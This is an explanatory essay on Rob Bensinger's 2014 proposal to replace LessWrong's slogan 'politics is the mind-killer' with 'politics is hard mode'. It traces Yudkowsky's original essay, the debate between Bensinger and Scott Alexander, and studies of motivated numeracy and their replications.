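# "Politics is hard mode": Rob Bensinger's alternative to the slogan "politics is the mind-killer"

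## Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and how its title became a slogan

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well and about artificial intelligence, use the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" to warn that political topics make otherwise sensible people think badly. It comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay of about five hundred words that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published on 18 February 2007. In July 2014 Rob Bensinger, a contributor to the forum, proposed replacing the slogan with "politics is hard mode", after the more difficult setting of a video game. Both men thought politics was harder to discuss well than most subjects, and neither wanted to ban political discussion, so the dispute is about how to warn people of the difficulty.

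Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2007 for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. It belongs to the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 and around which he founded the forum LessWrong in February 2009. Regulars there treat the Sequences as shared background and cite the titles in arguments, expecting other people to know what they mean, which is how a title can become a slogan.

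The word "mind-killer" comes from Frank Herbert's science fiction novel *Dune* (1965). In the book, members of a sisterhood called the Bene Gesserit train themselves to control body and mind, and they have a litany against fear that includes the line "Fear is the mind-killer". The hero recites it while one of them tests him with pain, and he passes. In the novel, the word describes a feeling that a trained person can notice, endure and get past. Yudkowsky replaced fear with politics and did not explain the allusion, so readers who know *Dune* may see a challenge in the title, while others see only a flat statement that politics kills minds.

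### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that politics was a matter of life and death in the groups in which humans evolved, and that it also affected sex, wealth, allies and reputation. Depending on which side of a quarrel they were on, people could be killed or could get rid of a hated rival. In his view, people still have the instincts that suited those conditions, so they respond to arguments about the minimum wage as though their lives were at risk, although they are not.

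Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary reasons obvious and cites no research for them. That leaves his explanation unsupported, but the advice later in the essay depends only on the observation that people reason worse about politics, whatever the cause. The wiki entry *Mind-killer* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical AI research, gives a non-evolutionary explanation, which is that political disputes concern things that people physically fight over or that governments enforce with their monopoly of violence. If that is right, people get heated in political arguments partly because of stakes that exist now.

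The essay's best-known line after the title is "Arguments are soldiers". Yudkowsky reverses Clausewitz's remark about war and politics and calls politics "an extension of war by other means". He argues that once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument that favours it and attack every argument that favours the enemy, whether or not the arguments are good. Admitting that an ally's argument is bad feels like stabbing one's own soldiers in the back. Psychologists call the wider habit motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants or one's group holds. Yudkowsky thinks intelligent people do this too. His example is people who weigh all sides evenly in their work as scientists but turn into "slogan-chanting zombies" when an issue has a Blue or a Green position. The colours belonged to rival chariot-racing factions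 in the Roman Empire, and he uses them to discuss partisanship without naming a party that some of his readers support.

In the discussion under thomblake's *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012), a LessWrong post about the essay and its reception, one commenter thought that Yudkowsky had if anything understated the problem, because politics gives people good reasons to back bad arguments as well as irrational impulses to do so. The commenter imagined a Roman who wants to stop the crowd from throwing heretics to the lions, and whose fellow citizens have begun to wonder whether some passing birds are an omen from Jupiter against the practice. It would be accurate to tell them that omens are worthless, but more useful to nod and say that eagles carry the most urgent omens of all. Another commenter agreed but warned that people who defend their allies' false claims in public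 may come to believe them.

The essay then turns to an example from AI textbooks, in the field of nonmonotonic reasoning. In ordinary deduction, a new premise never takes away a conclusion that one has already drawn. In nonmonotonic reasoning it can, because the rules hold only by default. The standard puzzle runs as follows. Quakers are usually pacifists. Republicans are usually not pacifists. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Each rule on its own gives an answer, and the answers clash. A cautious system draws no conclusion, a more permissive one treats either conclusion as defensible, and a third approach ranks the rules and lets the stronger one win. (Yudkowsky quotes the puzzle with "all" where the field has "usually", which would make it a plain contradiction. His complaint survives the slip.)

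This logic does not require Nixon. A musician who is also a baker would serve just as well, since bakers usually get up early and musicians usually do not. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would pick a case that rouses readers' political feelings, distracts them from the question and perhaps makes Republicans feel unwelcome in the study of AI. He answers that the author could not resist a dig at the other side, and compares this to trying to resist a chocolate cookie. In a footnote he adds that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat.

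This is a guess about the textbook author's motives, and the supposed insult is mild, since most people are not pacifists and don't mind being told so. Still, Nixon's opponents had used his Quaker background to accuse him of hypocrisy over the Vietnam War, so the example was politically charged for readers who remembered that. An example can also distract people without offending them, which is enough to support the advice.

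### What Yudkowsky advised, and what he did not

Yudkowsky advises writers who want to make a point about science or rationality to take their examples from outside contemporary politics. If the point is itself about politics, he suggests using an old case, such as Louis XVI during the French Revolution. If the topic really is a live controversy, such as attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, he says writers should discuss it but not blame the whole Republican Party, because some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are responsible.

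Yudkowsky says the last piece of advice applies even if the party really is at fault, because the community will do better if writers leave the accusation out. This asks more of writers than anything else in the essay, since they will sometimes have to omit something true and relevant. The omission lets readers of different parties keep talking to one another, but it is a large sacrifice for anyone who thinks blame is often the important part of a political question.

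Yudkowsky says he is not advising people to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view, under which editors describe the sides of a controversy without joining one. He calls politics "an important domain" to which individuals should apply their rationality, but "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality", or to discuss it, unless everyone in the discussion is already rational.

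That sentence counts against the view that the essay is only about the choice of examples. People go to LessWrong to learn rationality, and hardly anyone would vouch for the rationality of every participant in a thread, so a strict reader can infer a rule against political threads from the sentence without misquoting it. The later habit of avoiding politics goes beyond the essay but has some basis in it.

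The original wording also shows that Yudkowsky was giving the readers of one blog his opinion about good manners in argument. In the 2007 text, which thomblake quotes, he writes that he is not saying "Overcoming Bias should be apolitical". Later versions replace the blog's name with "we".

### How the title displaced the essay

Raemon's *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, reduces the essay to four claims. The first, that politics is the mind-killer, is the only one in the title. The other three follow from it: avoid needlessly political examples, use older cases for points about politics in general, and leave out digs at the whole opposing camp when writing about a current issue. Some people never read the essay, and those who did couldn't remember all of it, so they remembered the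 title and repeated it to their friends. Some of those friends heard it as "politics == boo", and the forum drifted into a vague norm of avoiding politics altogether. Raemon's complaint is that a separate and useful piece of advice got lost, though Raemon doesn't call the norm itself a mistake. To restore the advice, Raemon reprinted the whole essay under a title that contained it. The episode had also helped prompt an earlier post, "You Get About Five Words", about how little of a message survives when it has to reach many people.

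Raemon was writing from memory and had counted nothing, but LessWrong's index page for the Sequences' essays on politics is consistent with that account. The page is also titled *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, and its summary joins the essay's passages on evolution and soldiers, omitting the advice that stands between them in the original. A newcomer who reads only the summary learns why politics is dangerous but not what Yudkowsky wanted writers to do about it.

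Outside the forum, people used the title with even less explanation. In April 2012, readers of the economics site Econlib (2012) were discussing whether a person can take up a political cause and still think honestly. One reader's comment consisted of the forum's name and the essay's title. It may have been meant to point others to the essay, but those who didn't look it up would have seen only a verdict on the question.

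Gene Healy's *Down with politics* (2012) followed in September, in the Washington Examiner. Healy, a vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute who wrote about politics for a living, begins by admitting that he had not watched a second of that summer's party conventions. He wondered whether there were "sound intellectual reasons for recoiling from the political horse race", and one he found was that "politics is the mindkiller". The column includes other lines from Yudkowsky, about instincts that outlive their use and politicians who profit when voters cheer for them like sports fans, but only the slogan comes from the 2007 essay. Healy uses it to support turning away from party politics, which the essay does not recommend, although he ends with Yudkowsky's wish that voters would judge politicians as negligent employees, which is hardly a call to withdraw. The libertarian magazine Reason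 reprinted the column, and its notice, *Gene Healy on Why Politics Are Bad For Us*, begins with the slogan.

LessWrong readers discussed the column in the thread *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com* (2012) and disagreed about what "politics" meant in the phrase. One objected that politics is how people avoid raiding each other's villages, and asked what Yudkowsky proposed to put in its place. Another answered that nobody was calling the art of government a mind-killer. A third took the word to mean loyalty to a powerful camp, and pointed out that the forum discussed political principles all the time, usually politely. Someone else found that reading too narrow, because the forum's worst quarrels had been about feminism and "creepiness", where no party was involved, and suggested that the real cause might be personal identity. Each reading leads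 to a different rule about what to avoid, and readers can't tell from the slogan which rule to follow.

The plainest complaint from these years is thomblake's post of 26 January 2012, prompted by a run of political posts from what thomblake calls a "well-meaning troll" and by people's responses to them. Thomblake argued that the forum had drifted from the essay's intent. Yudkowsky had asked writers to find less charged examples, but readers were now voting down posts simply because they were political. Thomblake wanted politics to stay off-topic under most posts, with a thread or a separate forum set aside for it, but acknowledged that perhaps only "a few folks", including thomblake, had drifted.

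In an argument about the soldiers metaphor, one commenter stated the intended lesson of Yudkowsky's essay as "Don't talk about Politics on LessWrong", directly below a post explaining that this was not the lesson. Others understood the essay but preferred the norm against discussing politics that had developed instead. One called the taboo among the best things about the site. Another, who counted Raemon among the norm's supporters, described it as a sliding scale of penalties, with more leeway for people who showed that they knew what they were doing. The same commenter added that the forum could make an exception if necessary, for instance if Congress were considering a law on AI research. Someone also reported that political discussion at LessWrong's Melbourne meetups had done more harm than good. On the other side, a commenter complained that a vocal group now treated democracy, feminism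 and the purpose of juries as off limits, which made some real problems very hard to discuss. A commenter in the same discussion said that a poll on opening a politics thread had split about twenty in favour and twenty against.

One commenter argued at length that if a community keeps repeating that nobody can discuss politics productively, the calmest thinkers will avoid the subject and political debate will get worse without them. Skilled reasoners should therefore, in the commenter's view, practise on politics now and then. Even this commenter thought that the risks of a politics thread on LessWrong outweighed the benefits for the moment, and suggested a separate site.

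By then people were also applying the phrase to individuals. On the forum, "mind-killed" was slang for someone whose loyalty to a side had taken over their judgement on a topic. In thomblake's thread, one user justified voting down the troll's comments by saying their errors were "indicative of a killed mind". An angrier participant replied that the charge was a way to shut down debate by attacking the speaker. The first comment under Raemon's post describes a gentler use, for when someone wants to talk about politics but is plainly not ready to do it well. Telling them so is rude, whereas "politics is the mindkiller" applies to everyone and spares their feelings. But the commenter suspected that people who talk as if nobody can handle politics stop paying attention to who can.

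## Bensinger's case for saying "hard mode"

Rob Bensinger published *Politics is hard mode* (2014) on 21 July 2014, while he was working part-time with Yudkowsky, whose slogan he wanted to retire. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI (2014) had announced in March that Bensinger was helping Yudkowsky describe open problems in AI safety. Bensinger now helps communicate MIRI's research and strategy, according to its staff page, *Rob Bensinger*.

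The post came out of a Facebook conversation in which Miri Mogilevsky explained what she disliked about the mind-killer slogan. Mogilevsky was a blogger who often wrote about gender and did not consider herself a LessWrong person. Bensinger quotes her at length before making any argument of his own.

### Mogilevsky's complaint

Mogilevsky thought it odd to single out politics, because people form tribes over everything. Her example was a quarrel then going on in psychology, where researchers had failed to replicate some of the field's key studies and the argument that followed included charges of "bullying" and "witch-hunts". People took sides, and they got upset with others for being on the wrong side rather than for anything those others had said or done. This suggests that the difference between politics and psychology is one of degree, though politics may still be worse.

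She also found the word "politics" far too broad. If it covers more than elections and parties, a norm against it rules out many important subjects among people who might discuss them better than most. She asked whether it was "politics" for her to describe being a woman at mostly male gatherings. Many people would say it was, yet some of the men at those gatherings worried that so few women came, and they could have learned something from her.

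Mogilevsky then challenged Yudkowsky's claim in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* that politics is a terrible domain for learning or discussing rationality unless everyone present is already rational. She wrote that no such people exist, which is why the site is called Less Wrong and not "Always 100% Right". If people must wait for rational company before discussing politics, each of them has to work out their political views alone, without help from the people best placed to give it. Yudkowsky's advice that people should apply their rationality to politics "individually" is easily read as recommending this.

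Mogilevsky's last objection was to people who rolled their eyes and reminded her that politics is the mind-killer, "as though I am an errant child". She knew the dangers and had decided to accept them. She didn't mind people saying that they weren't interested in politics, or that they doubted they could be rational in a particular discussion and preferred to stay out. Another participant, Andrew Mahone, called this attitude of eye-rolling a "faux-rationalist version" of not bothering with politics. Mogilevsky agreed, but added that Yudkowsky did not seem to have intended this. She said that, like most outsiders, she had first seen the phrase in comment threads, and that she thought much better of the idea once she had read the essay.

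### Yudkowsky's reply and the sideways pull

Yudkowsky replied briefly in the same thread. He said he had not meant problems that a local group can deal with directly, and that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been clearer than "politics". He distrusted the claim that conventional national politics is the most important thing to discuss, both because one person can hardly influence a large community and because of Robin Hanson's principle about pulling a rope sideways.

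The principle comes from Hanson's *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007). Hanson asks readers to picture every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. The current set of policies is one point, and the task is to find which directions lead to better policies. Nearly all political argument concerns a handful of these dimensions, such as higher or lower taxes, or more or less regulation. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension accounts for 85% of the variation in US congressional votes. Hanson thinks this reflects how people form coalitions, and that many of the neglected dimensions matter a great deal to human welfare.

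Hanson compares the few popular dimensions of policy debate to ropes in a game of tug-of-war. Someone who wants a side's acceptance should pick a rope and pull, but someone who wants better policy should pull sideways, because few people will resist and few will have looked in that direction, which leaves more improvements to find. One more person pulling along the main rope barely moves it, and has little reason to think they know better than millions of others which way it should go. With taxes, for instance, Hanson would hold constant the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and then ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, or whether governments should tax height. Listeners will try to interpret any such proposal as being for or against taxes, however, and will suspect the speaker of disloyalty when they can't. Hanson concedes that it is harder to win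 support or attention for sideways proposals.

Bensinger replied that this "doesn't resolve the issue". Hanson's principle is about where people's effort is likely to achieve something, whereas the mind-killer slogan is a warning that politics makes people think less well. A meetup group can change its own rules far more easily than it can change the law, but its members may still split into factions over those rules, and local politics may still be a poor place to learn to reason.

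Yudkowsky's essay supports Bensinger here. If the trouble comes from instincts that suited life in small groups, a fight inside a meetup should trigger them at least as strongly as a debate in a distant parliament.

### Why a ban is hard to apply fairly

Restricting the ban to national politics would therefore leave part of the danger. Banning everything political raises what Bensinger calls a subtler problem. People decide instantly what counts as "political", and their partisan leanings may affect the decision. The status quo often seems apolitical, while objections to it seem political. A ban on politics therefore silences people who want to change a group's customs, because they have to raise the subject, but not people who are content to follow them.

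Bensinger links this point to Yudkowsky's *Pretending to be Wise* (2009), an essay about people who refuse to take sides in order to look mature. In one example, a school principal tells two fighting children that it doesn't matter who started it. This rule is convenient for the principal and for bullies, but bad for their victims. Yudkowsky argues that neutrality is "a definite judgment", which can be wrong like any other. He accepts that people may practise on calmer topics first, or decline to spend limited time and goodwill on a divisive one. He objects when they present either choice as a sign of superior wisdom, and says that a rationalist is not "too mature to talk about politics". Yudkowsky, who wrote the slogan, had therefore condemned the attitude behind the sneer five years before Mogilevsky complained of it.

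The fairness problem is worst where politics is also personal. The year before, LessWrong member daenerys had published anonymised stories from women, some of whom described being attacked or made to feel unsafe. If a forum bans such stories because they concern gender, Bensinger writes, some readers may conclude that they aren't allowed to mention a harmful custom at their own meetup. He argues that nobody can build a community or a circle of friends while forbidding whatever is personal. He does not claim to have a solution, but he has seen too little discussion of the problem to be confident that people know how to avoid it.

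One commenter objected that nobody had suppressed the stories. They had appeared in several articles and started a long debate, and some critics had objected only to daenerys's political use of them. Bensinger answered that LessWrong would have to define "politics" very carefully if it wanted to ban it. He said he wasn't accusing the site of having done so, or even saying that it shouldn't. The same commenter then listed ways of welcoming women that he considered apolitical, such as articles about women who had made important contributions to computer science. Someone else replied that these had the same fault as the stories, since they too drew attention to women at the expense of men. This disagreement supports Bensinger's point that politics is hard to define, but it doesn't show that people always draw the line in favour of the status quo.

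These arguments don't specifically support a new slogan. Someone could use "hard mode" to end a conversation about a meetup's customs, just as they could use "mind-killer", and the customs would stay the same. Bensinger called his proposal a "very small" first step. He started with "politics is the mind-killer" because it was among the LessWrong sayings most likely to come up in conversation with outsiders.

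### Seven reasons for the new phrase

Bensinger gives seven reasons for the change, the last of which he added after publication. They mix claims about the world with guesses about how listeners will react, and he offers no measurements to support the guesses.

Bensinger's first reasons concern accuracy. "Hard mode" presents the difficulty of thinking clearly as a matter of degree, and leaves room for other topics to be "Middlingly Hard Mode" or "Nightmare Mode". The psychologists' quarrel is a small piece of evidence that difficulty does come in degrees. The word "hard" also prompts people to ask "hard for whom?", because everyone knows that some people in some settings find a hard thing easier. Two German readers offered conflicting evidence on whether politics varies in this way. One commented that German parties have to form coalitions and so stay on speaking terms, and that the politicians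 he knew were thoughtful people who cared about the truth. The other answered with the example of a friend who was certain that the United States had shot down the airliner that had just crashed in Ukraine. It is a guess that listeners will actually ask "hard for whom?", and Bensinger claims only that people are "a little less likely" to overgeneralise.

Three more reasons are about insult and status. Bensinger writes that "mindkill" suggests contamination, sickness, failure and weakness. Outsiders who hear it may decide that LessWrong readers, or effective altruists (people who use evidence to look for the best ways of doing good), dismiss every political project without examining it. Bensinger wants anyone who believes that politics is always useless to argue for it openly rather than imply it through a word. He also thinks that telling people they are mindkilled sounds like calling them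 stupid or deluded, whereas telling them they are playing on hard mode is "very nearly a compliment", so they will be more willing to take advice. The old word may also call up stereotypes, some about women, of political activists as dumb or overemotional.

These are all claims about what listeners hear. The claim about insult has the best support. Mogilevsky had reported feeling talked down to, and a commenter under the post wrote that most of the entries on her blog consisted of her "getting horribly mind-killed about gender issues", which is hard to read as friendly advice. The claim about stereotypes has the least support, since Bensinger cites no example. The claim that "hard mode" would please people is a prediction, since hardly anyone had yet used the phrase for this purpose.

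Bensinger also says that "hard mode" encourages a growth mindset, the psychologist Carol Dweck's term for the belief that effort can improve one's abilities. Some topics may be too hard to discuss at all, but people who rank topics by difficulty have a reason to get better at them instead of only withdrawing. He grants that it may be wise to avoid politics but says people should not fear it, citing the line from *Dune* that the slogan borrows from, that fear is the mind-killer. His final reason is based on a frequent finding in psychology, that people see biases in others much more readily than in themselves. They are quick to call an opponent mindkilled and slow to wonder whether they are "a bit mindkilled" too. He hopes that they will find it easier to admit to struggling with a challenge than to having a defect, but he says only that the new phrase "might" help.

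A forum member called Ciphergoth, who read a draft, worried that "hard mode" wasn't frightening enough. Bensinger replied that this was a good thing, because people should learn of a danger that isn't obvious from arguments, such as those in Yudkowsky's essays, and not from a scary word that somebody chants at them. This is a fair principle, but it also counts against much of his own case, which rests on the new phrase having more pleasant associations than the old one.

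### The limits he set

Bensinger says the post is "not an attempt to get more people to talk about politics". He thinks "hard mode" is the better wording even for people who don't trust others, or themselves, to have a productive political conversation. People who need a frightening private reminder can, in his view, keep "politics is the mind-killer" or use his own suggestion, "politics is SPIDERS". He objects to using the old phrase on other people, especially when they don't yet trust the speaker or have already lost their tempers.

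In the comments, he narrowed the proposal further. He meant "hard mode" mainly as a substitute for "mind-killer" when someone wants to stop a political discussion, which he thought was the slogan's most common use. He admitted that he had no good short phrase for Yudkowsky's original advice to keep political examples out of discussions of other subjects, and said he would be happy to see several more specific phrases replace the slogan. Adopting "hard mode" would therefore not have restored that advice, which the slogan had pushed out of people's memories.

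### One argument, interrupted three ways

An invented example shows how the wordings differ. Eight people are at a meetup to talk about probability. Ana says her city should raise the minimum wage, Ben says this would put poor people out of work, and ten minutes later they are interrupting each other. Chloe wants the argument to stop.

Suppose Chloe says, "Politics is the mind-killer." Taken literally, the sentence applies to everyone, including her. But Ana and Ben are arguing and she is calm, so they will probably take her to mean that only they have stopped thinking clearly. If Ana answers that she is thinking perfectly well, she is denying that she has a kind of illness, and Chloe can't question the denial without insulting her. Bensinger makes this point in one of his comments, comparing the remark to an accusation of sin, which may offend even people who agree that everyone is a sinner.

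Now suppose Chloe follows the post's advice to speak as a "Humble Aspirant" rather than an "Aloof Superior". She says she is worried that she is too low-level for this discussion, and asks whether they could have it somewhere else or find a topic "closer to Easy Mode". This leaves open the possibility that Ana and Ben are up to the task. If they carry on, they are claiming an unusual skill, and Bensinger expects this to make them careful because they have invited everyone in the room to judge whether they have it. Chloe's wording is honest only if she doubts her own ability. If she thinks she is the only one there thinking clearly, she is saying something untrue to be polite, and Ana and Ben may notice.

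The last version comes from the comments. A reader suggested apologising for not being able to think clearly about politics and then adding, "It's the mind-killer." Bensinger liked the approach but preferred "it mind-kills me", since people can always take "it's the mind-killer" as a universal claim or a veiled attack. If Chloe says that the subject mind-kills her, she describes only her own weakness, so Ana and Ben don't need to deny anything or prove their skill. They can change the subject for her sake or continue in the kitchen.

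This wording keeps the violent verb but drops the video-game metaphor, which suggests that the offence came more from whose mind the speaker was talking about than from the violent metaphor. It is also very close to what Mogilevsky had said she would accept, which was people saying that they didn't think they could be rational in this discussion and would rather avoid it.

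## The case for keeping the stronger warning, and what the evidence shows

The most forceful reply to Bensinger came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and posted on LessWrong as Yvain. In the comments under *Politics is hard mode*, Alexander accepted that the new phrase was true but objected to its tone. He wrote that "hard mode" sounded "too metal" and that the proper response to it is "Bring it on!" He argued that calling driving with your eyes closed "hard mode" would also be true, but would be an equally bad way to warn people against it.

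Alexander also thought the video-game comparison failed in the most important way. A player who fails on a difficult setting knows it and can switch to an easier one, and a driver who hits a tree learns to keep their eyes open. Someone who reasons badly about politics gets no such signal, and can spend a lifetime mind-killed, damaging every community they join while thinking that everyone else is wrong. Alexander thought the old phrase, unlike the new one, conveys that politics clouds both people's judgement and their ability to notice that it is clouded.

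He also doubted that people would use the humble wording Bensinger recommended. Hardly anyone would say they were too low-level for a discussion, and the few who did would probably be the ones with some chance of handling it well. Everyone else would say that they were good enough and that the other person should bow out. If he is right, the phrase would leave the discussion to confident people while careful ones dropped out. One commenter replied that they often admitted to not knowing enough about a subject to have an opinion. But it is easier to admit to missing information than to poor judgement, and people using Bensinger's wording would have to admit to poor judgement.

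The argument about missing feedback is the hardest of these to answer. Alexander overstates it a little, since people who predict an election result or the effects of a law sometimes find out they were wrong, but most political arguments are never tested this way. Bensinger had started from a similar fact, that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and concluded that they need a word they can bear to apply to themselves. Alexander thought the word should scare them. Neither had evidence about which kind of word makes people check their own thinking.

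### Politeness, honesty and examples

Another commenter defended the old slogan as good manners. They granted that "hard mode" was closer to the truth, but compared "politics is the mind-killer" to the saying that startup ideas are worthless. That saying is false, since some ideas are good, but many people love bad ones, and a general rule lets listeners leave the conversation without insulting anybody. Likewise, when politics came up, the commenter guessed who in the room would get upset and checked their own state of mind. If they expected trouble, they said that politics is the mind-killer, meaning "It's not you, it's everyone". They asked readers not to explain this to people who would be hurt by it.

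That request shows that the speaker has judged particular people and is saying something general so that they won't notice. This works only if they take the phrase at face value, which Mogilevsky had not done. Bensinger replied that if the old phrase was harder to argue against, this was probably because people couldn't tell what it meant and so nodded along. Another commenter thought that people really used it to assure their group that other people's politics were mindkilled while their own were "just the normal background".

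Bensinger's alternative has its own problem with honesty. One commenter did not want to claim to be too low-level for a conversation where people were repeating shoddy arguments the commenter had seen a hundred times. The honest message would be that the conversation was a disgrace. Listeners may also find false humility condescending, whereas with "mind-killer" the blame at least falls on the situation rather than on anyone's intelligence. Someone else heard an unspoken "and also I'm going to lie to you" in Bensinger's suggested line about "Easy Mode", and preferred to say, "I would prefer not to discuss politics".

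Bensinger answered that LessWrong users usually err towards harshness, and that neutral wording is harder than it looks. For instance, if a speaker calls political discussion a bad use of their time, a listener who enjoys it may take this to mean that the listener's time is worth less. This is a fair criticism of that wording, but it hardly applies to saying that one would prefer another subject, which is close to what Mogilevsky had asked people to say.

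A commenter called shminux complained instead that "hard mode" missed the point of Yudkowsky's essay, which was its advice about political examples. Another commenter suggested "Politics makes for bad examples". That phrase would help a writer choosing an example but not a group already arguing, so it could be used alongside either slogan.

### Newcomers and the forum's reputation

Bensinger suspected that he and Alexander were mostly imagining different uses of the phrase, with Alexander thinking of a private reminder and Bensinger of a remark people make aloud in mixed company. He noted that 22% of respondents to the most recent LessWrong survey said they had read at most about a quarter of the Sequences. Some of them may have read the essay on politics anyway, since it is short and well known. But people who answer a forum's survey are probably keener than average, and outsiders who hear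 the phrase in conversation will have read even less. Alexander conceded that he couldn't tell Bensinger he was wrong if Bensinger had found in practice that the phrase put many people off.

Bensinger and Alexander disagreed more sharply about the danger to LessWrong. Bensinger wrote that the forum was not about to fall in love with politics, but risked looking arrogant and dismissive. Alexander thought this might be the crux of their disagreement. "As soon as we relax the taboo on it we are doomed," he wrote, and he cited the median page views for different kinds of post on his blog in 2014. Charity and statistics drew the fewest readers. Several subjects had medians of around 3,000 views, and politics was the highest of these. Posts on race and gender had a median of 8,000, and posts tagged "things i will regret writing", which he kept for very controversial political rants, reached 16,000,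 about five times the figure for rationality. On LessWrong itself, he said, a basic introduction to misogyny and "mansplaining" had received more than three times as many comments as a heavily researched guide to fighting procrastination.

Alexander's posts on race and gender, and his deliberate provocations, drew far more traffic than the rest. The figures don't show the same for politics in general, because his ordinary political posts did only slightly better than his posts on rationality. Page views also include visitors who follow a link from elsewhere and never return, so they don't show what LessWrong's regular members would read or write if the taboo on politics were lifted. The blog is slight evidence against his argument because, as one commenter remarked, Alexander seemed to write about politics all the time and had "not yet imploded". However, a single author can control a blog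 in ways that nobody can control a forum.

Comment counts have a similar weakness. Another reader noticed that the post on misogyny had the most comments but the fewest upvotes of the LessWrong posts Alexander mentioned, and suggested that people comment more when they disagree. This still partly supports Alexander, because a forum can fill up with arguments that its members don't much like.

His other example was a user called Eugene, who had downvoted people's posts en masse over political disagreements. By one account in the thread, the problem took years to detect and resolve and probably drove good people away. The case shows how much harm one partisan can do, but it happened even though the forum already had a taboo on politics.

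Bensinger agreed that it would be bad for LessWrong to become political, but he feared that a forum known for the message "boo politics" would put off people with skills in diplomacy and public relations, whom it would need if a controversy arose. One person replied that he had confused people who handle groups well with people who argue a lot about abortion, and that it would be better to look for business managers or captains of sports teams. Another compared his plan to a meetup in a rough part of town recruiting gangsters because they know about gang violence.

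These replies answer the case for recruiting political people, which Bensinger had not quite made, better than they answer the worry about contempt. On contempt, one reader who had never joined in wrote that the thread had put into words why they had been hesitant to get more involved. This is a single case, but page views could not have revealed it, because they don't count the people who stay away.

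### Which phrase makes overconfidence easier to challenge

Bensinger's best reply to the charge that "hard mode" invites boasting was that a boast is easy to challenge. In the meetup example, the others can ask Ben to prove his skill without insulting him.

This depends on who else is present. People who disagree with Ben will be glad to test his claim. People who share his politics may take their agreement with him as proof of his skill, and then nobody questions him. Alexander's fear is most realistic in such a group, where everyone feels up to the challenge and nothing shows them when they have failed. "Being mindkilled feels from the inside like clear thinking," one commenter wrote. Another wanted a short phrase for the feeling of getting in over one's head, since people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. The neatest suggestion was "I'm confident… too confident", which, unlike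 either slogan, prompts speakers to doubt their own certainty.

### Does skill protect people?

The phrase "hard mode" also implies that people who are better at reasoning will do better at politics. One commenter in the thread cited experimental evidence that people who can solve a numerical problem in a neutral setting get it wrong when the same problem is political. The commenter gave no source, but a well-known experiment by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and three other researchers fits the description closely.

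Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked which of two conclusions it supported. Some people read that the study tested a new skin cream. Others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same in every version, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the figures for one of the gun versions:

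| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

The correct method is to compare the shares of cities where crime rose. The share was 75% among cities with a ban and 84% among the others, so these data favour the ban. Two tempting shortcuts give the wrong answer. Someone who reads only the top row sees that crime rose in 223 cities and fell in 75, and concludes that the ban made things worse without checking what happened elsewhere. Someone who reads only the first column reaches the same conclusion by comparing 223 with 107, forgetting that the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

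Across all versions, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. The researchers had also used nine questions to measure everyone's numeracy, their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Of the people who scored in roughly the top tenth, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem.

The political gap was also wider among more skilled partisans. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who got seven questions right were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it hurt their side. Among partisans who got three right, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so its size was very uncertain even in the original study.

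In the experiment, numerate people lost most of their advantage when the correct answer was unwelcome, but they did no worse than others. The result therefore doesn't show that clever people are worse at accepting unwelcome facts. The researchers think people use their skill selectively. A liberal Democrat who glances at the table above gets the unwelcome impression that gun bans increase crime, so she looks again, and if she is good with numbers she finds the mistake. A conservative Republican gets a welcome impression from the same glance and stops there. Kahan and colleagues consider this rational for the individual, because one person's error about gun control changes no policy, while disagreeing with friends can do that person serious harm.

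### How well the finding has held up

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect of skill. Kahan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2017, and another team reported a failed replication that year. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned how far that study, which mainly tested a way of reducing bias, counted as a replication. The original researchers also suggested that such failures might come from small samples of easily recruited people. Persson and colleagues then ran a replication with a design registered in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and later researchers describe its results as mixed.

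In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed the complaint about samples by testing 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original table but applied them to five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People showed political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones.

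On gun control, the original topic, the results even leaned the opposite way, with a bias of about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, although the overall test for a difference was not statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted ten earlier attempts by other teams, of which one had reproduced the effect of skill, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results.

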